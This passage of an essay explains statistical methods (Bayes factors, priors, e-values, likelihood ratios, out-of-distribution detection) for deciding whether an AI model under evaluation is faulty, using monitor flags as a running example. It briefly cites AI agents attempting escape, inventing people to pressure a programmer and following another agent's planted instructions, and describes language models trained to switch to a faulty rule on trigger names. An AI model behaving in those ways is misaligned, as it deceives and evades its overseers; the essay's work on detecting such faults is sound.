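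Some of these reversals matter little. In one of Lovric's examples, with 50 observations and a p-value of 0.046, two reasonable priors give Bayes factors of 0.83 and 1.47 for the null hypothesis. These fall on opposite sides of 1, but both are too close to 1 to change anyone's mind. His example with 5,000 observations and a p-value of 0.05 is more serious, because the Bayes factor ranges from 0.62 to 20.7, depending on the prior. In the running example, if the evaluator spreads her prior evenly from 1 in 1,000 to anything above about 42 in 1,000, six flags become evidence that the model is acceptable.

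### Choosing an informed alternative

Defenders of the Bayes factor reply that a hypothesis without a prior makes no predictions, so there is nothing to compare with the data. Fowlie relays a remark, based on the statistician Bruce Hill, that we have no theory of the right prior, but we have no theory of the right price for groceries either, and nobody concludes that we should stop using money. On this view, wide priors cause trouble because hardly anyone believes them. Robert adds that an evaluator who rejects the baseline must then work with the alternative, so the alternative should be realistic.

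The reason for running a test can help an evaluator choose realistic priors. Jeffreys argued that the mere suggestion that a quantity is zero implies that it is probably small if it isn't zero. David Cox made a similar point: in most tests worth doing, the serious possibilities are the null hypothesis and values fairly close to it. On this reasoning, an evaluator could justifiably rule out a rate of one escape attempt in every two tasks, since earlier and cheaper tests would surely have exposed it.

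Cousins, a particle physicist, replies that genuine vagueness is common in his field. He describes a search for a rare particle decay. Earlier experiments had ruled out rates above one in 100 million, and the new one was to look for rates down to one in a trillion. The accepted theory predicted no decays that it could detect. Cousins thought there was about a 1 per cent chance that the decay would turn up, but found it hard to say at what rate. An evaluator looking for a kind of misconduct that no AI model has yet shown is in much the same position.

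Some statisticians have looked for a default prior that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. One is the *unit-information prior*, which contains as much information as a single observation. This lets the measuring apparatus determine the size of the Ockham factor, which Cousins finds odd when that factor is praised as a feature of Bayesian logic. It is also often unclear what counts as one observation. For an AI agent, it could be a run, a task or a single action. Bartlett suggested a prior that narrows as the sample grows, which cancels the effect of sample size, and *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) reaches a similar result with priors that express complete indifference to the sample size. Cousins reports that shrinking priors have not become standard.

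Another remedy is to use some of the data to set the prior. *Introduction to Bayesian Model Comparison* tries two priors that statisticians call uninformative on a coin with an unknown bias. After 65 heads in 100 flips, one prior favours a biased coin by about 8 to 1 and the other favours a nearly fair coin by more than 5 to 1. If we use the first ten flips, which include six heads, only to update the priors and then compare the hypotheses on the remaining 90, both priors favour a biased coin by about 18 to 1.

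This works less well for rare events. Suppose our evaluator starts from the vaguest alternative, with any rate from 0 to 1, and uses the first 1,000 tasks to update it. If three of the six flags come in each half, the second half favours the alternative by about 2.5 to 1, whereas the undivided data favoured the baseline by 24 to 1. But if all six come in the first half, the updated alternative predicts about seven more flags, none appear, and the second half favours the baseline by about 47 to 1. Robert points out that, with such methods in general, the answer depends on how one divides the data, and that different ways of averaging over the possible divisions disagree.

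The best source for the prior is probably a developer's record of the failure rates of past models that turned out to be defective, since their spread can serve as the prior for the next model. Where no such record exists, the evaluator can calculate the Bayes factor under several defensible priors and check whether the conclusion changes. For the six flags, any prior confined to rates between 1 and 10 in 1,000 gives a Bayes factor of at most 13 against the baseline, so the evaluator's prior odds matter more than the details of the alternative.

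### When to act

A 1.3 per cent probability that a model is faulty may justify a delay, depending on what is at stake. Robert treats a test as a step towards action, so the consequences of being wrong should determine the threshold for accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Let q be the posterior probability that the model is faulty. A false alarm, which delays an acceptable model, costs F. A miss, which releases a faulty one, costs M. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of delaying is (1 − q)F, and the expected cost of releasing is qM. Delaying is cheaper when qM is greater than (1 − q)F, or

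q / (1 − q) > F / M.

The left-hand side is the posterior odds. The evaluator should therefore act when the posterior odds exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 1 and she should act on whichever hypothesis is more probable.

Suppose a miss would be 200 times as bad as a delay, so the threshold is 0.005. With prior odds of 1 in 1,000, she needs a Bayes factor of at least 5 to justify a delay. The alternative of exactly 3 in 1,000 gives 13, so she should delay the release, even though the model is almost certainly acceptable. The spread from 1 to 10 in 1,000 gives 4.6, which is just too low to justify a delay. Two evaluators who agree about the prior odds and how much worse a miss is than a delay could therefore disagree about the release, but they would know that they disagreed because they had different views of how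 bad faulty models tend to be.

Different actions have different thresholds. Reading the six flagged transcripts takes about an hour. If spending that hour is a millionth as bad as missing a fault, and reading would reveal the fault, the threshold is a one-in-a-million probability of a fault. The probability is higher than that under all three alternatives, so she should read the transcripts.

When a miss would be catastrophic, the threshold for holding the model back may be so low that the prior odds already exceed it. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and prior odds of 1 in 1,000 are ten times too high. She should then hold the model back unless the test produces evidence of more than 10 to 1 in favour of the baseline. That requirement is sensible, but no p-value can meet it. Comparing the baseline with the vaguest alternative does meet it, giving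 24 to 1 in favour of the baseline even when the model produced three times the expected number of flags. A careless prior for the alternative could therefore lead her to release a model after a worrying result.

### An indicator for every data point

The comparisons so far concern the failure rate in a whole test, but the same calculation can judge a single observation. Astronomers use it to clean measurements of Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness reveals their distance. They measure each supernova's light repeatedly through several colour filters, and some of the measurements are faulty. Analysts often remove these by eye, and sometimes discard all the data from one filter because of a few faulty points. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should find millions of supernovae, far too many to check by eye.

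Leeney, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Anomaly Detection for Ia Cosmology*, give every measurement its own indicator, which is 1 if the measurement is normal and 0 if it is an anomaly. For a normal measurement, a physical model of the supernova predicts the brightness, and the likelihood L falls off as the measurement departs from that prediction. An anomaly could take any value in a plausible range of width Δ with equal probability, so its likelihood is 1/Δ. If p is the prior probability that a measurement is anomalous, the method flags it when

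p / Δ > (1 − p) × L.

This is Bayes' rule with a threshold of 1 on the posterior odds, as if a false alarm and a miss were equally bad. If p is 1 per cent and the plausible range is 100 standard errors wide, the method flags a measurement once it is about 4.1 standard errors from the prediction. If the range is 10,000 standard errors wide, the threshold rises to about 5.1, because the method penalises a vaguer alternative more heavily here too.

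For each measurement, the full likelihood adds the normal and anomalous possibilities, (1 − p)L + p/Δ. It multiplies these sums over all measurements, so the supernova can be fitted without first deciding which measurements are anomalous. Since each sum is at least p/Δ, one extreme measurement can't pull the whole fit towards itself. The method can also estimate the base rate p from the data, so it need not be guessed. When Leeney and colleagues applied the method to an existing set of supernova observations, it removed isolated outliers, rejected some filters entirely and kept good measurements in filters that an analyst might have discarded. The contaminated measurements were systematically brighter and bluer than the rest, which could have biased the distances.

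An AI evaluator could treat each transcript the same way. She lacks a physical theory of what normal transcripts look like, but she could use a monitor's suspicion score and take the scores of clean runs as the normal distribution. A blatant attempt to steal passwords would then produce much higher odds than a run just above the normal range, whereas both would get the same conformal p-value. However, she would need to know how quickly normal scores become rarer beyond the highest one she has seen. The simple product over data points also assumes that anomalies occur independently, which they didn't when agents in the UK AISI exercise followed instructions that another agent had left.

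The flat distribution for anomalies can be a bad choice. *Bayesian Anomaly Detection and Classification* (Roberts, Bassett and Lochner, 2019) adds a class for unknown anomalies to a list of known classes, and warns that if the prior for that class is completely wrong, the method may miss the anomaly. It suggests that researchers who don't trust any such prior should rank cases by how improbable they are under the known classes. Once someone has confirmed an anomaly, researchers can add it to the list as its own class and compare later cases with it directly. Before July 2026, hardly anyone had listed an agent that invents people to put pressure on a programmer as an alternative, but evaluators can now describe this behavior and look for it.

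## The case for combining the two

Bayes' rule can't assign probability to an explanation that nobody has listed. Suppose again that the only known fault has a rate of 10 in 1,000, and that the evaluator gives it even odds against the baseline. This time the new model produces nine flags, between the 2 expected of an acceptable model and the 20 expected of a faulty one. Nine flags are 15 times as probable under the fault as under the baseline, so the posterior probability of the fault is 94 per cent. But a model with that fault would produce nine or fewer flags in only about one test in 200, and an acceptable model would produce nine or more in only about one in 4,000. Probably neither hypothesis is right. The calculation can't reach that conclusion, because the two posterior probabilities have to add up to 1.

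Some statisticians therefore use tail probabilities to check whether a model describes the data at all, and Bayes' rule to draw conclusions from a model that has passed that check.

### Criticism and estimation

George Box, a statistician at the University of Wisconsin, set out this division in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), calling the two jobs *criticism* and *estimation*. For Box, a statistical model includes the prior, so it gives a probability to every possible result before any data arrive. These probabilities form the *prior predictive distribution*, and its value at the observed result is the marginal likelihood. To criticise a model, Box adds up the probabilities it gave to all results that were no more probable than the observed one. If the total is very small, he distrusts the model; otherwise, he estimates the unknown rate with Bayes'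 rule.

In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982), Box works through ten trials with an unknown success rate. The prior centres on a rate of 0.2 and carries as much weight as 20 earlier trials. Three successes give a tail probability of 0.42, so he sees no reason to doubt the model, but eight give 0.0013. With eight successes, Bayes' rule would still produce a posterior, with an average rate of 0.4, far from both the prior's 0.2 and the observed 0.8. Calculating that posterior does not show that the prior and the data disagree.

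If the prior allows only one rate, Box's check is an ordinary significance test, and he considered this the most satisfactory justification for such tests. With a baseline of exactly 1 in 1,000, the tail probability of six flags is again 0.0165. The check can also allow for differences among acceptable models. Suppose their rates follow a gamma distribution, a standard choice for rates, with a mean of 1 in 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in 1,000. The tail probability then rises to 0.042, because some acceptable models have rates well above the average.

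The evaluator can check a whole list of hypotheses in the same way. With even prior odds, the list that failed her at nine flags predicts results around 2 half the time and around 20 the other half. Results no more probable than nine flags have a total probability of about 0.005 under this prediction, so she should look for a third explanation. Box gives a similar warning, using three models with posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If an unlisted fourth model is a thousand times more probable, given the data, than the other three together, adding it to the list reduces the winner's probability from 0.998 to about 0.001.

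Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that nobody can list every model that might be right. This answers the strict Bayesian objection that evaluators should have listed any other explanations they take seriously. Adding "none of the above" to the list doesn't help much, since it is hard to say how probable the data are under an unknown hypothesis, and that probability might change the posterior substantially. When the true explanation is missing, the posterior concentrates, as more data come in, on whichever listed models are closest to the distribution of the data, and these may still be badly wrong about what the evaluator wants to know.

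In the dispute over results that never happened, Box accepts the likelihood principle for estimation, where the investigator temporarily assumes that the model is true, but rejects it for criticism, because an investigator who doubts a model needs to know what other results it predicted.

An overall check doesn't show which assumption has failed. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, therefore recommend specific checks in a fixed order. An investigator first checks the assumptions about how individual observations vary, including whether they are independent, then checks the prior, and estimates the unknown quantities only if both pass. Our evaluator would first look for clusters of flags and only then ask whether six flags are too many. She needs the full record of the test to find clusters, because the count alone doesn't show them.

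### Checks on a fitted model

The prior predictive distribution depends heavily on the prior, which is a problem if the evaluator chose a vague one for convenience. She can instead fit the model to the data and check whether the fitted model would produce similar data. In this *posterior predictive check*, she draws a rate from the posterior, simulates a test of 2,000 tasks at that rate, and repeats this many times. The tail probability is the share of simulated tests at least as extreme as the real one.

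Critics complain that this uses the data twice, once to fit the model and again to test it. With the gamma prior, six flags raise the estimated rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.7 in 1,000. The fitted model produces six or more flags in 15 per cent of simulated tests, compared with 4.2 per cent before fitting. Fitting the model to the surprising result makes that result look less surprising, so the check is less likely to expose a bad model.

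In *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), Andrew Gelman replies that low power of this kind isn't a problem, because it only means that the model fits that aspect of the data almost automatically. On this view, the evaluator should test an aspect of the data that the model wasn't fitted to. Suppose a tenth of her tasks involve passwords, she planned to check these separately, and four of the six flags come from them. If the rate is the same for every task, the probability that at least four of six flags come from password tasks is about 0.0013. This probability doesn't depend on the rate, so estimating the rate from the same data doesn't weaken the check.

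Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge a continuing dispute, which they trace to the statisticians María Jesús Bayarri and James Berger, over whether posterior predictive checks are too weak to be useful. Others have proposed modified checks with more power. Gelman and Shalizi point out that everyone in the dispute agrees that the reason to use tail probabilities is that they can discredit a Bayesian model without a specific alternative.

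Gelman and Shalizi assume their models are false, so they use checks to learn how a model fails. They describe a study of how redrawing electoral districts affects elections in American states. The usual statistical model assumed that redrawing shifts the advantage towards one party by a constant amount. A graph of the data against the fitted model showed this was wrong, so the researchers tried a model in which the effect could vary. They found that redrawing mainly reduced whatever bias a state's map already had. They hadn't thought of this alternative beforehand, so they couldn't have included it in a model comparison.

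An explanation suggested by the data has an unfair advantage when it is tested on the same data. If the evaluator sees that four of the six flags are on password tasks and proposes a fault that affects passwords, those six flags will support it, so she needs new tasks to test it. Box's rule of thumb is to spend no more than a quarter of the time and money on the first experiment, because its results usually change what the investigator wants to know next.

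### Converting a p-value into a Bayes factor

Sometimes an evaluator has only a p-value, for instance from a published report, and wants to know how strongly it could count against the baseline. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, offer a formula for the largest Bayes factor that a p-value can support:

largest Bayes factor = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), for p below 1/e, or about 0.37.

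The formula comes from treating the p-value itself as the data. If the baseline is true and the data are continuous, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the density of p is 1. If something is wrong, small p-values should be more common. A simple model of this is the density ξp^(ξ−1) with 0 < ξ < 1, where a smaller ξ puts more of the probability near zero. Since the density under the baseline is 1, this expression is also the Bayes factor against the baseline. It is largest at ξ = −1/ln p, and substituting that value gives the formula.

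| p-value | Largest Bayes factor against the baseline | Smallest posterior probability of the baseline, from even prior odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 0.0165 | 5.4 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 1.8% |

If the baseline started with a probability of 50 per cent, a p-value of 0.05 therefore leaves it with at least 29 per cent, even when the alternative is as favourable as the formula allows. Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, had already found lower limits on the baseline's probability for wide classes of priors, and these limits were much larger than the p-value for both normal and binomial data.

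However, the alternative of exactly 3 in 1,000 gave a Bayes factor of 13 for the six flags, well above the supposed maximum of 5.4. The formula assumes that the p-value under the alternative follows the density above or one with similar properties, which suits a mixture of slight and severe faults. A single-rate alternative doesn't meet this condition, and 3 in 1,000 is the rate that fits six flags best. Counts also break the assumption of continuous data, since the evaluator's p-value can be 0.0165 or 0.0045 but nothing in between. Even an alternative spread evenly from 1 to 6 in 1,000 gives a Bayes factor of about 8. For a small count, 5.4 is a useful warning against reading too much into the p-value, but it isn't a strict limit. The formula also presupposes a precise baseline, so Casella and Roger Berger's objection that hardly anyone believes one applies here too.

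*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) proposes reporting the odds that an alarm is correct instead of the p-value alone. Before the test, the evaluator can divide the power of her rule by its false alarm rate. If she raises the alarm at six flags, her power is 0.55 when the true flag rate is 3 in 1,000, and her false alarm rate is 0.0165, so the ratio is about 33. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the odds that an alarm is correct are about 1 to 30. This ratio averages over all results that would trigger the alarm. Once she knows that the count was exactly six, the relevant figure is the Bayes factor of 13, which is lower because six is the weakest of those results.

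### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

Fowlie describes another compromise, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in the 1950s. An evaluator computes a Bayes factor, then uses it as a test statistic by calculating how often the baseline would produce one at least as large. With the alternative of 3 in 1,000, the Bayes factor rises with every additional flag, so it ranks results in the same order as the count does. She would report both the Bayes factor of 13 and the p-value of 0.0165.

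She can control false alarms without calculating that p-value. Kerridge's theorem shows that if the baseline is true, the probability of a Bayes factor of at least t against it is at most 1/t. If she raises the alarm only when the Bayes factor reaches 20, her false alarm rate can't exceed 5 per cent. The same guarantee holds for any *e-value*, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the baseline is true.

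One way to understand e-values is as winnings in a game that is fair if the baseline is true. The evaluator starts with £1 and bets all her money on every task, at odds fixed in advance. If the task produces a flag, her money triples. If it doesn't, she keeps 0.997/0.999 of it, or about 99.8 per cent. For an acceptable model, the expected multiplier is

0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × (0.997 / 0.999) = 0.003 + 0.997 = 1,

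so on average she neither gains nor loses. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios from the earlier task-by-task calculation. After six flags in 2,000 tasks, she has £13.40.

The running total is an *e-process*. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, who use e-processes to audit AI systems, define one as a sequence of values whose expected value is at most 1 at whatever point the tester stops, if the baseline is true. The tester may decide when to stop in the light of the results so far. *Ville's inequality* follows from this:

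P(the total ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and stops as soon as she has £20. If she had more than a 5 per cent chance of getting there, she would expect to end with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

The £13.40 is therefore not enough to reject the baseline at the 5 per cent level, although the p-value of 0.0165 would reject it. If the evaluator looks only at the final total, she needs seven flags, which would give her about £40. Her chance of catching a model with a rate of 3 in 1,000 falls from 55 per cent under the p-value test to 39 per cent. The actual false alarm rate of this stricter rule is only 0.45 per cent, so for a single test of fixed length she has given up power for protection she doesn't need.

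In return, she can look at the results as often as she likes. An evaluator who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every task, and stops when it falls below 0.05, will eventually reject an acceptable model. With the e-process, the 5 per cent guarantee covers the whole test, so she can raise the alarm whenever her total passes £20. This means the order of the flags can matter. If the sixth flag had come by about the 1,800th task, her total would have passed £20 and she could have raised the alarm then. The later tasks without flags would have brought the total back down to £13.40, but the alarm would still have been valid.

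She can also carry on after an inconclusive result. Suppose her total never reached £20 and she runs another 1,000 tasks. She continues from £13.40, and a single early flag would take her past the threshold. Over 1,000 tasks, her money typically grows by a factor of about 3.7 if the model's true rate is 3 in 1,000, and typically shrinks to about 0.4 of what it was if the rate is 1 in 1,000.

The alternative matters less here than in model comparison. The false alarm guarantee holds even if no faulty model has a rate of 3 in 1,000, since the evaluator is only betting on that rate. It also holds if the acceptable model's rate is below 1 in 1,000, because the bets are then unfavourable to her. But a poor alternative makes the test less powerful. If she had bet on a vague hypothesis that weights every rate from 0 to 1 equally, the six flags would have left her with about 4p of her original pound.

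The 5.4 from the conversion formula isn't an e-value, because the formula uses the ξ most favourable for the observed p-value. If the evaluator fixes ξ at one half before seeing the data, then ξp^(ξ−1) is a valid e-value, and a p-value of 0.0165 gives 3.9. This is lower than the 13.4 because the conversion uses only the p-value, not a specific bet on a rate near 3 in 1,000.

### Two detectors in a simulation

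Ruah, Simeone and Al-Hashimi (2022), in *Digital Twin-Based Multiple Access Optimization and Monitoring via Model-Driven Bayesian Learning*, tested a "Bayesian" anomaly detector against a "frequentist" one. They simulated four wireless devices that send data to a shared receiver. A digital twin, a computer model of the network, learned its normal behaviour from 20 or 50 time steps of data. Ruah and colleagues then disconnected one device and measured how well each detector noticed the change. They set the detectors' thresholds so that both caught 80 per cent of anomalies:

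| Time steps used for learning | False alarm rate, Bayesian detector | False alarm rate, frequentist detector |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Despite their names, the frequentist and Bayesian detectors used neither p-values nor Bayes factors. The frequentist detector fitted a single model of normal behaviour and scored new data by their likelihood under it. The Bayesian detector kept many models consistent with the learning data and measured how much their likelihoods for the new data disagreed. A large disagreement meant that the new data depended on something the twin hadn't learned well. Neither detector had a description of a disconnected device, so both tested new data against a baseline.

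The Bayesian detector's advantage is therefore not evidence for or against comparing rival models. The advantage may come from accounting for uncertainty about the baseline, as Ruah and colleagues suggest, but the two detectors also used different priors and were tested on only one kind of fault.

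## Whether an anomaly can be detected without describing the alternative

A test can find a fault that nobody has described. Both detectors in the wireless simulation detected a disconnected device, although neither had a description of one. How often a test finds such faults depends on what the tester chose to measure. For example, a total count of flags is the best possible test for some faults and useless for others, and a theorem from 1933 helps explain why.

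### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Neyman and Pearson asked which test has the most power for a given false alarm rate. If the baseline H0 and the alternative H1 each give a definite probability to every possible result, the answer is to use the likelihood ratio:

raise the alarm if P(D | H1) / P(D | H0) > c,

where the tester sets c to get the false alarm rate she wants. No other rule with the same false alarm rate, or a lower one, catches the alternative more often.

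In the proof, a tester chooses which results will trigger the alarm while keeping the false alarm rate within a fixed limit. Each result she adds to the list raises the false alarm rate by its probability under the baseline and raises the power by its probability under the alternative. To get the most power within the limit, she should start with the results that add the most power relative to the false alarms they add, which are those with the highest likelihood ratio.

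She can calculate a p-value without an alternative, but she needs one to say which test is best. Sometimes a rough description is enough. If a fault raises the flag rate equally on all 2,000 tasks, the likelihood ratio increases with every flag, whatever the new rate is. Therefore, among rules with the same false alarm rate, raising the alarm at six or more flags is the most powerful against every higher flag rate.

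A fault might instead affect only some tasks. Suppose again that 200 of the tasks involve passwords. An acceptable model should produce 0.2 flags on these, and the probability of two or more is 0.0175, almost the same as the 0.0165 for six or more flags overall. The evaluator could use either rule:

| Model under test | Alarm at six flags in total | Alarm at two flags on password tasks |
|---|---|---|
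| Acceptable: 1 in 1,000 on every task | 1.65% | 1.75% |
| 3 in 1,000 on every task | 55% | 12% |
| 10 in 1,000 on password tasks, 1 in 1,000 on the rest | 18% | 60% |
| 10 in 1,000 on password tasks, none on the rest | 1.6% | 60% |

The model in the last row produces about two flags in total, the same as an acceptable model, so a test based on the total count detects it no better than chance.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no test of a single case can beat random guessing against every alternative. A test statistic reduces the data to one number, and many datasets share the same number. The test cannot detect a fault that changes which of those datasets occur but not how often each number occurs. The evaluator's choice of statistic therefore determines which faults she can detect,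 even if she never describes an alternative.

### Unfamiliar images with high likelihoods

Machine-learning researchers have faced this problem in *out-of-distribution detection*, which means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. One long-standing method is to train a generative model, which learns how probable each possible input is, and to flag inputs with a low likelihood. This method tests each input against a baseline without specifying where unfamiliar inputs might come from.

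The method failed in a surprising way around 2018. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) recounts that a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images. Yet the images generated by the same model never resembled house numbers. Models trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing.

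Researchers usually score such detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On the clothing and digits, the likelihood scored about 0.09, so reversing its rankings would have given a good detector, with a score of about 0.91.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced this to the background. Most of an image's likelihood came from its empty pixels, and digits have more of those than clothes do. They found a similar problem when they trained a model on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tried to use it to detect classes discovered later. A sequence's likelihood depended heavily on its share of the bases G and C, which varies widely among bacteria and is weak evidence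 of whether a class is new.

To fix this, they trained a second model, of the background, on copies of the same data in which they had replaced some of the pixels or bases at random, typically 10 to 20 per cent. This destroyed the distinctive patterns but kept the general statistics. They then scored each input by the ratio of its likelihoods under the two models, so that the background's contribution to both would cancel out.

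| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC of the likelihood | AUROC of the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The improvement on DNA was modest. At a true positive rate of 80 per cent, the false positive rate fell from 66 to 47 per cent, which is still far too high for most uses. Ren and colleagues also used some unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, to choose the amount of random replacement, then tested on bacteria discovered after 2016. The ratio was therefore tuned with a little information about what unfamiliar data look like.

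### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues tried to repair the original method without describing an alternative. They started from the fact that the most probable single outcome may practically never occur. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. Nobody will ever see it, because vastly more sequences have about 600 heads. A sequence of 1,000 heads should make us suspicious because its probability is too high to be typical.

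Their *typicality test* therefore flags likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. It compares the average log-likelihood of a batch of inputs with the average for the training data. To set the threshold, it draws many batches from familiar data that the model was not trained on and records how far their averages stray from the training average. With the model trained on images of animals and vehicles, the test flagged 42 per cent of batches of two house-number images, all batches of ten, and about 1 per cent of familiar batches.

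The likelihood-based test failed when the unfamiliar data happened to have ordinary likelihoods. The rival test, maximum mean discrepancy, compares images by how the model responds to them. Neither test uses a stated alternative. The following results are for one type of model trained on clothing images, with batches of ten images.

| Test | Clothing (false alarms) | Handwritten digits | Letters in various typefaces |
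|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 4% | 100% | 1% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 5% | 27% | 100% |

These two general tests have almost the same false alarm rate but different weaknesses. The typicality test detected every batch of digits but missed almost every batch of letters, while maximum mean discrepancy detected every batch of letters but missed about three quarters of the digit batches. Larger batches didn't help the typicality test detect the letters, because the letters had nearly the same average likelihood as the clothes.

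### The argument for likelihood ratios

Many researchers regarded likelihood ratios as a fix for a method that should have worked without them. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue that the ratio was the right method from the start and that the other method's failure was not a paradox. In their example, familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while unfamiliar data have the same mean but a much smaller standard deviation.

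If the unfamiliar values have a standard deviation of 0.1, they almost never lie more than 1.96 from zero, which is where the 5 per cent of familiar values with the lowest likelihood fall. A test that flags low likelihoods therefore has a power of about zero, even with a perfect model of the familiar data. A test based on the likelihood ratio flags values within 0.063 of zero. It also flags 5 per cent of familiar values, but it detects 47 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

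Zhang and Wischik accept low likelihood as a sign of an outlier, a value that is extreme for its own source. But out-of-distribution detection means deciding which of two sources a value came from. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the likelihood ratio is the best score for this decision. Bayes' rule gives the same ranking, because the posterior probability of the unfamiliar source rises with the ratio. When the alternative is fully specified, frequentist and Bayesian methods can therefore differ only in where they set the threshold.

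Flagging inputs that have a low likelihood under a model implicitly compares that model with an alternative in which all inputs are equally probable. The likelihood ratio for this comparison divides every likelihood by the same constant, which doesn't change the ranking. Other methods replace the constant with a more realistic alternative, such as a model trained on a large collection of miscellaneous images, or a distribution in which images that compress to a small file are more probable.

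This hidden alternative depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose an evaluator records how long each run of an AI agent takes, and the times follow an exponential distribution, in which shorter times have a higher density. A test that flags low densities will flag only very long runs. If she records the logarithm of the time instead, the density is highest near the average time and low at both ends, so the same test will also flag very short runs. A likelihood ratio would be the same on both scales because the conversion changes both likelihoods by the same factor.

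Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also use the lemma, but draw a more guarded conclusion. A ratio is optimal if its alternative is correct but, like any other statistic, has less power against other alternatives. They think comparing detection methods makes sense only once researchers have agreed which unfamiliar sources they care about. Lily Zhang (2024) later told physicists and statisticians in *Understanding and Mitigating Failures in Anomaly Detection* that the right method depends on assumptions about the alternative, while acknowledging that some statistics work well in practice without a clear justification.

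### Whether a better baseline would be enough

Zhang and colleagues disagree with Zhang and Wischik about why the image models failed. On their account, the models estimated the baseline poorly, and describing the alternative was unnecessary. A collection of animal and vehicle images contains no house numbers, so a perfect model of it would give house numbers a probability of zero, and the original method would detect every one. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* supports this account for one family of image models, which learn more about how neighbouring pixels relate to each other than about what a picture shows.

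Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer an explanation that leaves room for both views. For data from any source Q, the average log-likelihood under a model is

average log-likelihood = −(divergence of Q from the model) − (entropy of Q).

The divergence measures how badly the model fits the source, and the entropy measures how varied the source is. House numbers are simpler and less varied than photographs of animals and vehicles, so their low entropy can raise their likelihood by more than the poor fit reduces it. In a likelihood ratio, the entropy appears in both terms and cancels on average. But Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if the two sources had no images in common and the model were perfect, the divergence would be infinite, and no difference in entropy could offset it. Since this doesn't happen in practice, they accept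 that poor models are probably part of the problem.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If poor estimates are to blame, an evaluator should collect more clean runs to improve her baseline. If the sources overlap, even a perfect baseline won't be enough. Zhang and colleagues show that in that case no test can separate the sources perfectly, and a wrong model of the familiar data can detect anomalies better than the true one. Overlap seems normal for AI agents. A faulty agent and an acceptable one can both look up a web address or retry a failed login, and many transcripts could have come from either.

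More recent experiments suggest that a better baseline doesn't reliably improve detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) degraded a statistical model of an image classifier's internal features in steps, and it detected unfamiliar images better at every step. Among image models of different sizes, those that fitted the familiar data better were not consistently better detectors.

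Li and colleagues also tested detectors that measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. They trained a classifier to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training hadn't required the classifier to learn what separates a dog from a cat. Larger classifiers compute more features, but many of these are irrelevant to detecting any given kind of unfamiliar image. Keeping only the relevant features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse, so a researcher needs examples of what she is looking for before she can choose which features to keep.

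### Experiments on "quirky" language models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tried general tests on language models, with results that varied just as much. The study, mainly from the AI research group EleutherAI, is a practical attempt at ARC's idea of looking for anomalies in a model's internal workings.

They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to behave differently depending on a name in the prompt. With a name from an "Alice" group, the model should answer correctly. With a name from a "Bob" group, it should use a faulty rule of thumb that sometimes gives the right answer. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects.

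The detectors learned normal behaviour from trusted easy questions with four of the Alice names. They then had to pick out the Bob cases among hard questions with twelve other Alice names and twelve Bob names, so a detector could not succeed by flagging every unfamiliar name or every hard question. Detection was mostly easier in an earlier version of the task that used one fixed name for each character, which suggests that detectors had been responding partly to the name.

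Johnston and colleagues measured several internal quantities. The simplest were the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Others were estimates of how much each part of the network influenced that answer. "Online" detectors used only the trusted set and scored new cases by their distance from it. "Offline" detectors also used the test cases, without labels for which were anomalous, so they could roughly estimate the alternative.

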